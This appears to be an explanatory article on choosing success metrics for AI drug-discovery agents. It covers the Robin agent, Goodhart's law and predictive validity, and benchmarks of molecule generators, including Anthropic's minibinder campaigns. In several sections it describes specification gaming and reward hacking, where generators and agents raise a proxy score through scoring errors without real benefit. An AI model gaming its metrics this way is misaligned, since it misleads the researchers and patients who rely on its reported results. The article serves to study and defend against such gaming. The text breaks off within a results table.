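# Choosing success metrics for AI-driven drug discovery that resist gaming

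## How a drug is discovered, what AI agents do, and how a measure becomes a target

AI-driven drug discovery uses artificial intelligence to find and develop new medicines. For a long time this meant software with a single job, such as predicting whether a molecule will bind to a given protein. It now also includes research agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of research with little human direction. Anyone who trains such an agent, chooses among its outputs or pays for its work needs a success metric, a measured quantity used to judge how well it did. The obvious metric is whether patients live longer or better, but this usually isn't known until ten years or more after someone proposes the molecule, and for most molecules it is never known. Nearly every metric in use is therefore a proxy, a measure used in place of the goal because the goal is slow, costly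 or hard to observe.

### From a target to a patient

A drug programme usually begins with a target, most often a protein, whose activity researchers hope to change to treat a disease. They screen compounds against it, modify the promising ones to make them more potent and less toxic, and test the best of these in cells and animals. Many candidates get no further. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of rodent studies of acute injury, found that only 251 of 1,257 studies led to a human trial for the same or a related use. Among the 83 drug therapies whose regulatory outcome it could classify, three won approval as new drugs for the use tested in animals.

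Trials in people come in three phases. The table below describes them much as *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* does. The success rates are from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which draws on the industry database Citeline.

| Stage | What it mainly tests | Share that succeed, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, usually in a few healthy volunteers | 47% |
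| Phase 2 | First signs of effect, in small trials with patients | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Effect and safety at scale, at the treatment dose | 55% |
| Regulatory review | Whether the evidence justifies sale | 92% |

Multiplying these rates gives a drug that enters phase 1 a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, reported a 7.9% chance for 2011 to 2020 and an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of ten years for 2025. Including the laboratory years, the whole path takes more than 13 years.

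High failure rates in drug trials are not new. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled published failure rates back to 1963 and found that about 90% of drugs entering trials failed in the 1960s, about 80% in the 1980s and about 91% in the 2010s. They attribute roughly 77% of failures to biology, meaning the drug did too little, did harm, or did not reach the right part of the body. Several of these researchers belong to groups that promote or sell alternatives to animal testing, so their view of the cause deserves some caution, but their failure rate agrees with the industry's own figure.

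Drugs are most likely to fail in phase 2, when they first have to show some effect in patients. Everything an agent or a chemist can measure before then is a proxy for a result that most programmes do not achieve. Approval does not guarantee that a drug will help patients. Regulators sometimes approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or scan result used in place of an outcome patients would notice, and even a good drug helps only if doctors prescribe it and someone pays for it.

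### What a research agent does: the case of Robin

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent as a system built on a large language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. An agent can break the goal into steps, run searches, write code and correct some of its own errors. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a well-documented example in drug discovery. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a wasting of the central retina and the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

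Robin started with only the name of the disease. It wrote questions about the illness, and a literature-search agent called Crow answered them. Robin drew on 151 papers to identify ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, and proposed a cell-culture experiment for testing drugs against each one. A separate language model compared the proposals two at a time, and a statistical model turned the wins and losses into a ranking. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, swallows and digests worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. The top-ranked proposal was to find drugs that make it swallow more.

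The project acquired its measure of success at this step. The judge's instructions call for a strong preference for biological relevance, and also for simplicity, a fast readout and ease of use in a standard laboratory. These are reasonable criteria, but they mean that convenience helped determine what would count as "working".

Robin next went through about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Another agent, Falcon, wrote a long report on each, and the judge ranked them by comparing 300 randomly chosen pairs. FutureHouse had built the judge's prompt from the choices of human experts, and on average 7.25 of its top ten matched theirs. When shown the same pair again, the judge repeated its choice 88% of the time, while the experts did so only 61% of the time. No drug had yet been tested on cells, so these respectable results show only that the ranking consistently follows expert opinion.

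People then picked the top five entries and ran the experiment on a standard line of retinal cells. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of photoreceptors, which such cells clear away in the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead "due to availability". A third agent, Finch, analysed the readings and found that a compound called Y-27632 made the cells swallow more. Robin recommended a follow-up on gene activity, which showed a threefold rise in the activity of a gene for a fat-exporting pump. Robin then proposed more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, an eye drug that Japan has approved for glaucoma.

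Ripasudil raised swallowing 7.5-fold over untreated cells in Finch's analysis, but only 1.75-fold in a human scientist's analysis of the same data. The preprint describes only one difference in method, a background correction that hardly changed the results and so cannot explain a fourfold gap. The researchers had also tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, and they concede that a proper comparison would need more doses. Ripasudil increased swallowing in both analyses, but the size of the effect, which is what a metric would record, depended heavily on who analyzed the data.

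Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote in FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". This is largely true, but people decided how many drugs to test, changed the material the cells were to swallow, carried out every physical experiment and wrote the prompts that Finch's analysis relied on. A May 2026 update reports publication in *Nature*, tests in primary human cells and a second candidate drug.

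The team's measure was several steps removed from the goal, which is for people with the disease to keep their sight. To achieve that, the drug would have to slow the degeneration, which would require better clearance by the pigment cells in a living eye. The team instead measured clearance by a cell line in a dish, using the glow of beads after three hours. Each link between that measurement and patients' sight is plausible, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Robin's makers told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that ripasudil needs further validation before it can be called a viable treatment. This caveat can get lost in retelling. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, a think tank's advice to policymakers, says Robin confirmed the drug's "efficacy in lab experiments".

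### Three ways a metric acts on an agent

A metric can be a training reward. In reinforcement learning for molecule design, a model proposes a molecule, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring molecules more likely. *Fairness Definitions and Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drug Discovery* (Shakeri, de Souza Santos and Far, 2026) reviews systems whose rewards include docking scores, which are computed estimates of how well a molecule fits its target, and a formula for "drug-likeness". After enough rounds, any mistakes in the scoring rule also shape which molecules the model proposes.

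The same number can instead be used to select among finished outputs or whole models. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, generates many candidate algorithms, keeps the highest scorers and generates new ones from them. Robin's tournament also worked by selection, as did its laboratory test, which determined the drugs it proposed in the second round. A company that tries two agents on a benchmark and buys the higher scorer is selecting between whole agents. Selection doesn't change the underlying model, but with enough candidates it can exploit the measure's flaws as much as training can.

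Metrics also influence the people who run the agents. ITIF reports that Robin got through 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand, and also cites money saved per drug and approvals per year. If a team's next grant depends on such a figure, the team will choose the disease, write the prompts and decide when to stop with that figure in mind. Those choices will steer the agent towards improving the figure, even if the agent is never shown it.

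### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Specification gaming means meeting the stated measure without achieving what it was meant to represent. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes it as following the letter of the instructions but missing their intent. When the measure is a training reward or a score, it is usually called reward hacking. An agent can do this without malice or even awareness. If an agent were rewarded for the glow in Robin's assay, a compound that happened to fluoresce at the right wavelength would score very well even if no cell had swallowed anything. A blind search would find such a compound as readily as an agent trying to cheat.

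The more general observation is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Goodhart's own claim was narrower. He wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. In its simplest set-up, nobody can observe the true goal $G$ directly, but everybody can observe a proxy $M$, and a decision-maker accepts whatever has $M$ above some threshold.

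*Regressional* Goodhart is selection on noise. Write the proxy as the goal plus random error, $M = G + \varepsilon$. Picking high values of $M$ picks good drugs and lucky errors together. If both parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true value of a candidate that scores $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m,$$

where the two variances describe how much candidates really differ and how noisy the test is. If these are equal, half of any impressive score is luck. The drug example is a familiar one: the best of ten compounds in a screen usually looks weaker when the lab repeats the test. No inexact measure escapes this, although the top scorer remains the best bet.

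*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection favors candidates outside the range where anyone has checked that the proxy tracks the goal. For example, a model fitted to small, soluble molecules might give its highest score to a very large, greasy one that will not dissolve.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when people try to improve an outcome by changing a measure that is correlated with it but does not cause it. For example, a drug may lower a blood protein that rises with a disease but does not cause it, leaving patients no better off.

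*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, a team that earns a bonus for each drug candidate might put forward molecules it expects to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with the possibly invented story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them.

These mechanisms often occur together. Only the adversarial one requires someone to want something other than the stated goal, so the other three can affect even an honest agent in a well-run laboratory.

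*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it makes the true outcome worse. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, with long tails favouring the strong form. By that reasoning, an assay that is always slightly off is a safer target than one that is usually right but occasionally very wrong.

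### Arguing from drug companies to agents

Research agents are too new to have a record in patients. The early figures for AI-assisted drugs, such as the 75% phase 1 success rate that IQVIA (2026) reports for programmes at small companies, mostly concern safety. But drug companies have worked for decades under the measures that people now propose for agents. They have counted candidates and approvals, run trials on surrogate endpoints and sought orphan designation, a legal status for rare-disease drugs that brings tax, fee and exclusivity advantages. Large sums depended on the results, and enough time has passed for researchers to study how patients fared.

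Much of that experience should apply almost unchanged to AI agents, because three of the four mechanisms depend on how a measure relates to a goal and little on who is optimising. If lowering a particular laboratory value does not lengthen life, lowering it with a molecule that an agent designed will not lengthen life either.

The adversarial part transfers less well to AI agents. Agents search faster than any company department, and Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects grow with the amount of optimisation applied to a proxy, so they think the problem is especially pressing for AI. Agents also have no licence or reputation among doctors to lose, and they don't fear lawsuits. These risks have presumably restrained companies somewhat, in which case the corporate record understates what an agent would do with the same target. The record is a better guide to which measures will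 stop tracking patient benefit than to how quickly that will happen.

There are also differences in the other direction. The company that deploys an agent can still be taken to court, and people still make most of the late decisions, on trial design, pricing and what to tell a regulator, where much of the corporate gaming took place. An agent also has no shareholders. Its operators can log every step, change the metric, and rerun the process to see what the agent does differently, which no regulator has ever managed with a drug company.

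## Stating the goal and measuring how far a proxy lies from it

Robin's makers wanted people with macular degeneration to keep their sight, and they measured the glow of beads in a dish. To say how far apart those two things are, someone has to write the goal down in units that a person could in principle count. For a medicine the natural unit is a year of healthy life:

$$H = N \times g \times T - L$$

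$N$ is the number of patients who take the drug, $g$ is the average gain in their quality of life over the best existing treatment, $T$ is the number of years the gain lasts, and $L$ is the health they lose to side effects. Quality of life runs from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health), so $H$ is measured in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at a quality of 0.5. When a drug prolongs life, each added year counts at its whole quality, because the patient would otherwise be dead and score 0.

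Suppose 10,000 people take an eye drug that improves their quality of life by 0.05 for eight years, and its side effects take away 300 healthy years in total. Then $H$ is 4,000 − 300, or 3,700. If an older drug already gave them 0.04 of that 0.05, $H$ drops to 500, although the molecule and its results against placebo are the same.

Health economists already do versions of this calculation. *Value‐based pricing*, a study of drug funding in Ontario, multiplies the QALY gain per patient by the number of new cases in a year. *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* uses the same approach to value research, and counts the lifetime gain over "prior practice". Prior practice is easier to beat than the best existing treatment wherever doctors had been slow to adopt that treatment, so a small change of wording can inflate $H$.

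### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission from $H$ is cost. *Population health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy, Woods and colleagues, 2024) adds up the health gained from drugs recommended between 2000 and 2020 by NICE, which advises England's health service on what to buy. According to the LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines*, the drugs delivered 3.75 million years of full health for £75 billion, and the same money might have bought 5 million years through existing services. Judged by $H$ alone, the drugs were a great success. *Value‐based pricing* converts a drug's extra cost into QALYs, at the price the health system will pay for one, and subtracts that from the health gained. At $50,000 per QALY, a drug that adds half a QALY for an extra $50,000 shows a net loss of half a QALY.

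Access and fairness are missing too. $N$ is the number of people who get the drug, and it doesn't reflect who they are or who went without. One extra month for 120,000 people and ten extra years for 1,000 people both total 10,000 years, but many people would not consider them equal.

The formula also leaves out the value of knowledge. For years, it was impractical to test drugs against hepatitis C because researchers could not grow the virus reliably in cells. They then built replicons, cut-down viral genomes that copy themselves in cultured cells. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, describe replicons as critical to the first wave of drugs that act directly on the virus and rapidly cure the infection. Yet a replicon by itself has an $H$ of zero because it does not treat patients. A well-run trial that rules out a mechanism also has an $H$ of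 zero, even if it spares ten other companies from testing it.

Even the quantities in the formula are hard to measure. The OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* points out that nobody can measure healthy life-years gained with much precision, because doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a drug, and diagnosis and surgery change in the meantime. Some health systems do pay by estimated QALYs, but for an agent in a laboratory, $H$ is mainly a standard for judging proxies.

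### The chain from computed score to health gained

Between a molecule on a screen and a value of $H$ lies a series of measures, each standing in for the one after it.

| Measure | Usual wait for an answer | What separates it from the next measure |
|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Seconds to hours | Errors in the model; molecules unlike those used to build it |
| Laboratory assay | Hours to weeks | Repeat runs that disagree; no liver, blood flow or immune system in the dish |
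| Animal study | Weeks to months | Small groups; species differences; doses and timing that no clinic could match |
| Phase 1 and 2 trials | Years | Few patients; short follow-up; strong placebo responses in some diseases |
| Phase 3 trial and approval | About ten years from the first human dose | Trial patients and comparators that differ from ordinary practice |
| Health gained | Years or decades after sale begins | Other changes in care that blur the drug's own share |

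Drugs that work in animals can fail in people at a very high rate. Scannell and colleagues cite a 2007 count of stroke drugs, which found that at least 883 candidates had shown some efficacy in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them in people, and two had unequivocally worked. For tirilazad, one of the failures, the typical animal received the drug ten minutes after its stroke, while the typical patient received it five hours after. The animal results may well have been accurate for treatment at ten minutes.

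A score that takes a second to compute is what an agent needs for learning, since it can try a molecule, see the number, adjust and try again millions of times. But each attempt is also a chance to stumble on an error in the scoring program, and no independent person stands between the molecule and its score. A phase 3 trial is much harder to exploit in this way. It gives one answer per drug, on an outcome the company had to name in advance, and often neither the patients nor the assessors know who got the drug. (People have found other ways to game late measures, mostly through the choice of endpoint and comparator.)

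But the trial's result arrives too late to guide decisions. An agent that learned only from $H$ would get two or three rounds of feedback over a human career. That feedback would also be hard to interpret because, as Scannell and colleagues note, many projects end for reasons unrelated to the tests that selected the drug.

### Predictive validity

A correlation can express the distance between a proxy and the goal. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, define predictive validity as how closely a test's ranking of candidates would match their ranking on a more definitive later measure, given large samples. Scannell's later work takes usefulness in patients as that later measure. In both papers, predictive validity is a correlation coefficient, $r$, which is 1 for a perfect guide and 0 for a useless one. Predictive validity differs from reliability, which only means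 that repeat measurements agree. Robin's judge was fairly reliable, but its predictive validity is unknown.

Strong correlations between neighbouring links in the chain don't guarantee a strong correlation between its ends. Suppose an assay correlates at 0.7 with the animal result, and the animal result at 0.7 with benefit in patients. The assay's correlation with benefit could then lie anywhere from about zero to 1. If the errors at the two links are independent, that correlation is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and after four such links it is 0.24. Companies mostly check a decision only against the next step, so a screening method can look successful for some time while adding nothing, as Scannell and Bosley warn.

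The effect of $r$ on a search is easy to work out under one assumption, that the true value $G$ and the score $M$ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate that scores $m$ then has an expected true value of $rm$, which is the regressional Goodhart formula in standardised units. If an agent scores $n$ candidates and keeps the best,

$$E[G_{\text{top}}] = r \times E[\max(M_1, \dots, M_n)].$$

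The expected maximum of a million draws is 4.86. With $r = 0.4$, the winner's expected true value is 0.4 × 4.86 = 1.94 standard deviations above the average candidate. The expected maximum of a thousand draws is 3.24, and with $r = 0.6$ this gives 0.6 × 3.24, which is also 1.94. The better test therefore finds as good a winner, on average, among a thousand candidates as the worse test does among a million. The maximum grows slowly, roughly as the square root of $2 \ln n$, so searching a thousand times as many candidates raises the winner's expected true value by only half, the same increase as moving $r$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

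An expected value of 1.94 does not guarantee a drug. If one candidate in a thousand is good enough to work in patients, the threshold is 3.09, and the winner exceeds it roughly one time in ten under either test.

Scannell and Bosley worked with this chance of success rather than the average, and found that over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in $r$ matters more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates. When $r$ is very low, even screening several orders of magnitude more candidates barely helps. In an example from Scannell and colleagues, one candidate in a thousand is good and there are 10,000 to test. Raising $r$ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of selected candidates that would work, from 5% to 10%. If $r$ stayed at 0.4, a company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement.

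Their historical example is antibiotics. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably a few hundred dyes on infected mice and found the first sulfa drug. Around 2000, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screening campaigns against bacterial targets, with up to 500,000 compounds in each, and found no broad-spectrum candidate worth a clinical trial. On the formula above, the best of 200 compounds at $r = 0.8$ has an expected value of about 2.2, and the best of ten million at $r = 0.2$ has about 1.1. Both correlations are assumed, because nobody measured them. The comparison is also uneven, because a broad-spectrum drug is harder to find than what Domagk was looking for. Scannell also believes that a long decline in the validity of the industry's tests explains much of its falling productivity. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that hypothesis, which comes from someone whose consultancy has sold advice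 to firms that make such tests.

A more awkward objection is that $r$ is nearly impossible to measure. Only candidates that passed the early tests reach patients, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence also takes a sample in the hundreds. Scannell and colleagues suggest running drugs with known effects through a test, where enough exist, and otherwise asking experts for an estimate with a range, such as 0.7 with 90% confidence that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8. This is rough, but it seems better than the usual alternative of ignoring $r$ and reporting throughput, which managers can count. Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that an AI supplied with results from bad disease models will only make its mistakes faster.

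Pass rates can't substitute for $r$ either. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (Mellnik and Scannell, 2025) separates the result a trial reports, the drug's true effect on what the trial measures, and the drug's real worth. In the paper's example, the trial succeeds 39% of the time whatever the value of $r$, because success depends on the size of the measured effect and the noise around it, while $r$ determines only what that effect is worth. If an agent's candidates pass more often, the agent may be proposing better drugs, or the tests may be less relevant.

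### Why the correlation falls when an agent searches

The value of $r$ depends on both the test and the population of candidates, although the calculation above treats it as a fixed property of the test. Scannell and colleagues borrow the physics term "domains of validity" for the conditions under which a test's output is predictive. For example, cancer researchers screened drugs on fast-growing cell lines for decades, and found drugs that work well against fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemia but much less well against most others.

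An agent that searches for high scores will tend to leave the domain of validity, as in extremal Goodhart. Suppose that, in the earlier case of $r = 0.4$ and a million candidates, the scoring program also overestimates one molecule in 10,000, at random, by six standard deviations. The correlation across all candidates hardly changes, from 0.400 to 0.399, and a validation study on a few hundred molecules would probably miss the problem. But the million candidates include about a hundred flawed ones, and one of those will almost certainly get the top score. The expected maximum of a hundred draws is 2.51, so the winner's expected true value is 0.4 × 2.51, or about 1.0. This is no better than the agent would have done by searching a hundred molecules without the flaw. If it had searched only a thousand molecules, it would have had about a 90% chance of encountering no flawed ones.

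That example assumes blind search, and an agent that learns from its scores does worse. Once it finds a high-scoring but flawed molecule, training makes similar ones more likely, until most of its proposals share the flaw. If some chemical change enlarges the scoring error, further gains in score come from that error alone, and $r$ approaches zero among the agent's own proposals.

Chemists have had a similar problem without AI. In his conversation with Lubroth, Scannell recalls that early target-based programmes optimised compounds for potency first. The compounds turned out to be very poor in other ways that mattered, and by the time they reached realistic tests nobody could rescue them. By contrast, he says, the chemists who developed drugs against stomach acid in the early 1970s did some of their optimisation in live animals, where they could observe acid output, the drug's passage through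 the body and side effects all at once. Each round was slow and covered few compounds. Scannell's account fits the mechanism, but it is one practitioner's memory and not a measurement of a fall in $r$.

A value of $r$ estimated before an agent starts work is therefore likely to be too high, and anyone who relies on it should estimate it again on the agent's own high-scoring output. Some drop is expected even if the proxy has no error to exploit, because the top candidates differ so little in score. With $r = 0.6$ overall, the correlation within the top 1% of scores would be only about 0.23. A figure well below that would suggest that the agent has found an error to exploit.

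### What strong rewards do to unmeasured work

A reward also changes how a worker divides effort between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who needs two things from one worker but can measure only one. Both tasks draw on the same limited attention, and the job is worthless if the worker entirely neglects the unmeasured one. For a fixed wage, the worker will put in a moderate amount of effort and divide it as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, the worker moves all effort to it because time spent on the other task earns no bonus, and the value of the job falls to zero. Within the model, the best contract that makes pay a linear function of the measure therefore has a bonus of zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

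Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. The general result is milder than the extreme case. The reward for a measurable task should be weaker when the other tasks competing for a worker's attention are harder to measure. This depends on the tasks competing, because if doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the first can help both.

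In drug discovery, it is easy to count the molecules that pass a test but hard to count the work of asking whether the test resembles the disease, repeating a surprising result and recording what failed. This work raises $r$ or reveals that it is low, so a large bonus for hits draws effort away from what makes a hit worth having. Scannell says that people who know a disease model is poor rarely admit it, because they fear their programme will be cut.

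An AI agent with a limited budget of computing time and experiments faces the same trade-off as an employee with a limited working day. A fixed wage is harder to apply to AI, because a system that learns only from reward learns nothing from a constant one. The closest equivalent is probably to keep the easily measured score out of training and instruct an already capable model to do the whole job. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other remedies that apply more directly. When performance is hard to measure, an employer can restrict what the worker may do instead of relying on rewards. The employer can also split the job, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another worker the rest. A laboratory might let one agent optimise binding and have a person or a separate agent, not rewarded for the binding score, decide whether binding matters.

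### Five questions to put to any metric

1. Can it rise without the goal? Look for the cheapest way to raise the number. In Robin's assay, a compound that glows by itself would do it. If the cheapest way does nothing for patients, a strong enough search will probably find it.

2. Who controls its inputs? Whoever picks the doses, the samples, the comparator or the method of analysis can move the result without improving the drug, as the two analyses of ripasudil showed.

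3. Who defines its categories? "Hit", "new drug" and "rare disease" all have boundaries, and a count goes up when someone moves the boundary.

4. How long until anyone knows the answer? An agent can train on a number that arrives in seconds, but it will also have had millions of attempts at exploiting it. A number that arrives in ten years can still settle what a company gets paid, long after the agent has gone out of use.

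5. What would expose a false gain? The best answer names a held-out test, meaning one on data or experiments that the agent could not see or influence, along with who will run it and when. If nobody can describe a result that would count against the reported gain, nobody should pay for it.

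## Computed scores and laboratory hit rates

Computed scores are the earliest measure of a design, and molecule generators learn from them directly. The next measure is the laboratory hit rate, the share of designs that pass a physical test. It depends on the designs, but also on who picks the targets and who decides what counts as a pass.

### Four scores and one reward

A docking program tries many positions for a molecule in a pocket of a protein, adds up the estimated energies of the contacts in each position, and returns the best total. *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) uses QuickVina, which takes about 0.05 seconds per molecule at its fastest setting. QuickVina's search is partly random, so a molecule's score can vary between runs.

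Docking estimates only one of the properties a drug needs, so generators usually combine it with other scores. The quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED) runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how closely eight properties, including weight and greasiness, match those of existing oral drugs. The synthetic accessibility score (SA) estimates how hard a molecule is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10 (very hard). Learned affinity predictors are an alternative to docking. One of them, Boltz-2, is a neural network trained on past measurements that predicts the joint structure of a molecule and a protein and estimates how tightly they bind.

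Saturn, one of the generators in *PMO-Dock*, learns from this reward:

$$R = \frac{s}{20} \times \text{QED} \times \frac{10 - \text{SA}}{9}$$

Here $s$ is the docking score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. A molecule with $s = 10$, a QED of 0.7 and an SA of 3 gets a reward of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.78, or 0.27. Because the terms multiply, a zero on any of them makes the reward zero. Otherwise, a gain in one term can offset a loss in another. If $s$ rises from 10 to 12.5, QED can fall from 0.7 to 0.56 without lowering the reward. The formula has no term for toxicity or solubility, so it does not directly penalize Saturn for generating toxic molecules.

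### How generators exploit the scores

Docking programs add up a molecule's contacts with the protein, so bigger molecules tend to score higher. Greasy atoms also make favourable contacts in most pockets. A generator rewarded only for docking scores therefore drifts towards large, greasy molecules that dissolve badly and stick to many proteins. The formula includes QED partly to prevent this, since QED penalises both size and greasiness. This only partly works because, as Shakeri and colleagues warn, a good average QED can hide a skewed spread of weight and greasiness.

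Learned predictors are weakest outside their domain of validity, and a hard search tends to lead there. Thomas, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery*, tuned a reinforcement-learning method for a benchmark of 23 design tasks. The average score of its ten best molecules, summed over the tasks, rose from 15.9 to 17.6 out of 23. But the share of its molecules that passed filters for odd structures and unusual properties fell from 62% to 27%, and the share that were unique from 97% to 45%. A chemist who relied on the raw score would therefore have received mostly molecules that the filters reject. The tuned method still had the better top ten after filtering, so the tuning was useful when combined with the filters.

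The same researchers then used Boltz-2 as the reward, with JNK3 as the target. JNK3 belongs to a large family of similar enzymes called kinases, and a useful drug would have to bind it without binding most of the others. The generator greatly improved the predicted affinity within 10,000 molecules. But separate models covering 430 kinases predicted that the molecules designed for the usual binding site would also bind many other kinases, far more than known JNK3 binders do. Thomas and colleagues suggest that Boltz-2 may favour features common to kinase binders in general, so the generator learned to make molecules that resemble kinase drugs. In a second run, aimed at a different pocket, the best design contained a chemical group that is probably unstable or impossible to make, although SA scores in that run stayed good.

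A generator can also stay too close to the training data and return a known binder with a small change. Thomas and colleagues checked for this and found that their top 500 molecules bore little resemblance to known JNK3 binders.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, built a "generator" that took molecules from the training set and inserted one carbon atom at random. It scored almost perfectly on validity, uniqueness and novelty. They also split the data on known binders in half, trained a predictor on each half, and rewarded generators using only the first predictor. The first predictor's scores rose well above the second's, which suggested that much of the apparent progress was specific to one predictor. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small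 molecules*, attributed this gap to the predictors themselves. They found that the two predictors already disagreed about ordinary molecules, and that the gap closed with better predictors. Both explanations support keeping a second predictor, trained on separate data, out of the reward and distrusting any gain that doesn't also appear in its scores.

Biased data can make a predictor unreliable even before a generator is used. DUD-E, for years a standard collection for testing such programs, contains known binders for 102 proteins and many more "decoys" that presumably do not bind. In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to tell binders from decoys, and it did about as well when they repeated the training without the protein. The network had learned how DUD-E's compilers chose the decoys, but little about binding. Rewarding a generator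 with such a score would favour molecules that resemble DUD-E's binders, whatever the disease.

### What PMO-Dock found

*PMO-Dock* tests four current generators on 25 docking tasks, 11 for development and 14 held out for the final comparison. In some tasks the generator must find molecules that pass set thresholds for docking, QED and SA. In others it must improve a given molecule while keeping it similar to the original, or find one that binds a chosen pocket more strongly than a related pocket. Each generator can have at most 1,000 or 3,000 molecules scored, depending on the task. No generator did best on every task. In the threshold tasks for the two held-out proteins, 56% of Saturn's molecules passed, compared with 1% for the weakest generator. *PMO-Dock* calls this share a "hit rate", although nobody made or tested the molecules.

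Held-out tasks stop developers from tuning a method to particular proteins, but they can't expose errors in the docking program, because the same program scores those tasks. Simonyan and colleagues therefore looked for reward hacking in three other ways.

They first inspected the generated molecules by eye and saw no unrealistic structures. This rules out the crudest failures, but a molecule whose structure looks normal can still get its score from an impossible position in the binding pocket.

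They then rescored the molecules with AutoDock Vina, an established docking program. The correlation between the two programs' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.97, depending on the method and the set of molecules, so the generators were not simply exploiting quirks of QuickVina. However, QuickVina is a faster version of Vina and uses the same scoring function, so comparing their scores cannot detect errors in that function.

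The third check is more informative. It used PoseBusters, a program that tests whether a docked molecule is physically plausible, for example whether its atoms overlap with the protein's. Of the 1,335 top-scoring molecules, 55.7% passed every test, compared with 77.3% of 308 real ligands docked in the same way. The comparison somewhat favors the real ligands, because each was docked into a protein structure that scientists had solved with that ligand in place. Even so, some of the generators' best scores probably come from positions that no real molecule could take.

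The pass rate was lowest, at 42.9%, in the tasks that reward selectivity for one pocket over another. The reward depends on the gap between two docking scores, so a molecule looks selective if the program fails to find a good position for it in the second pocket. To reduce this risk, Simonyan and colleagues docked each molecule three times at a more thorough setting. The benchmark showed no blatant hacking, but the results support running a physical check on the top-scoring molecules, with known ligands as the baseline.

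### Anthropic's binder campaigns

In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported a much larger test with real proteins. Shanehsazzadeh (2026) describes the methods in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, had to design minibinders, which are small proteins that bind to a target protein.

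The agents received the names of 16 targets, a protocol of about 16,000 words and a budget for cloud computing. They chose where on each target to bind, installed and ran open-source design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. People made no design decisions. Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the designs and measured their binding. Anthropic shuffled the sequences and did not reveal which model produced each one or how it was ranked, and neither laboratory saw the other's data.

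One target, the protein mature GDF-8, clumped in both laboratories and gave unreadable signals, so Anthropic excluded the 120 designs against it as inconclusive. That left 1,320 designs against 15 targets. Of those designs, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder.

| Campaign | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 13 targets in one 48-hour session | 88 of 390 | 22.6% |
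| Mythos Preview, 13 targets in one 48-hour session | 104 of 390 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, 15 targets, each in its own 24-hour session | 158 of 450 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, two targets, each in its own 24-hour session | 4 of 90 | 4.4% |

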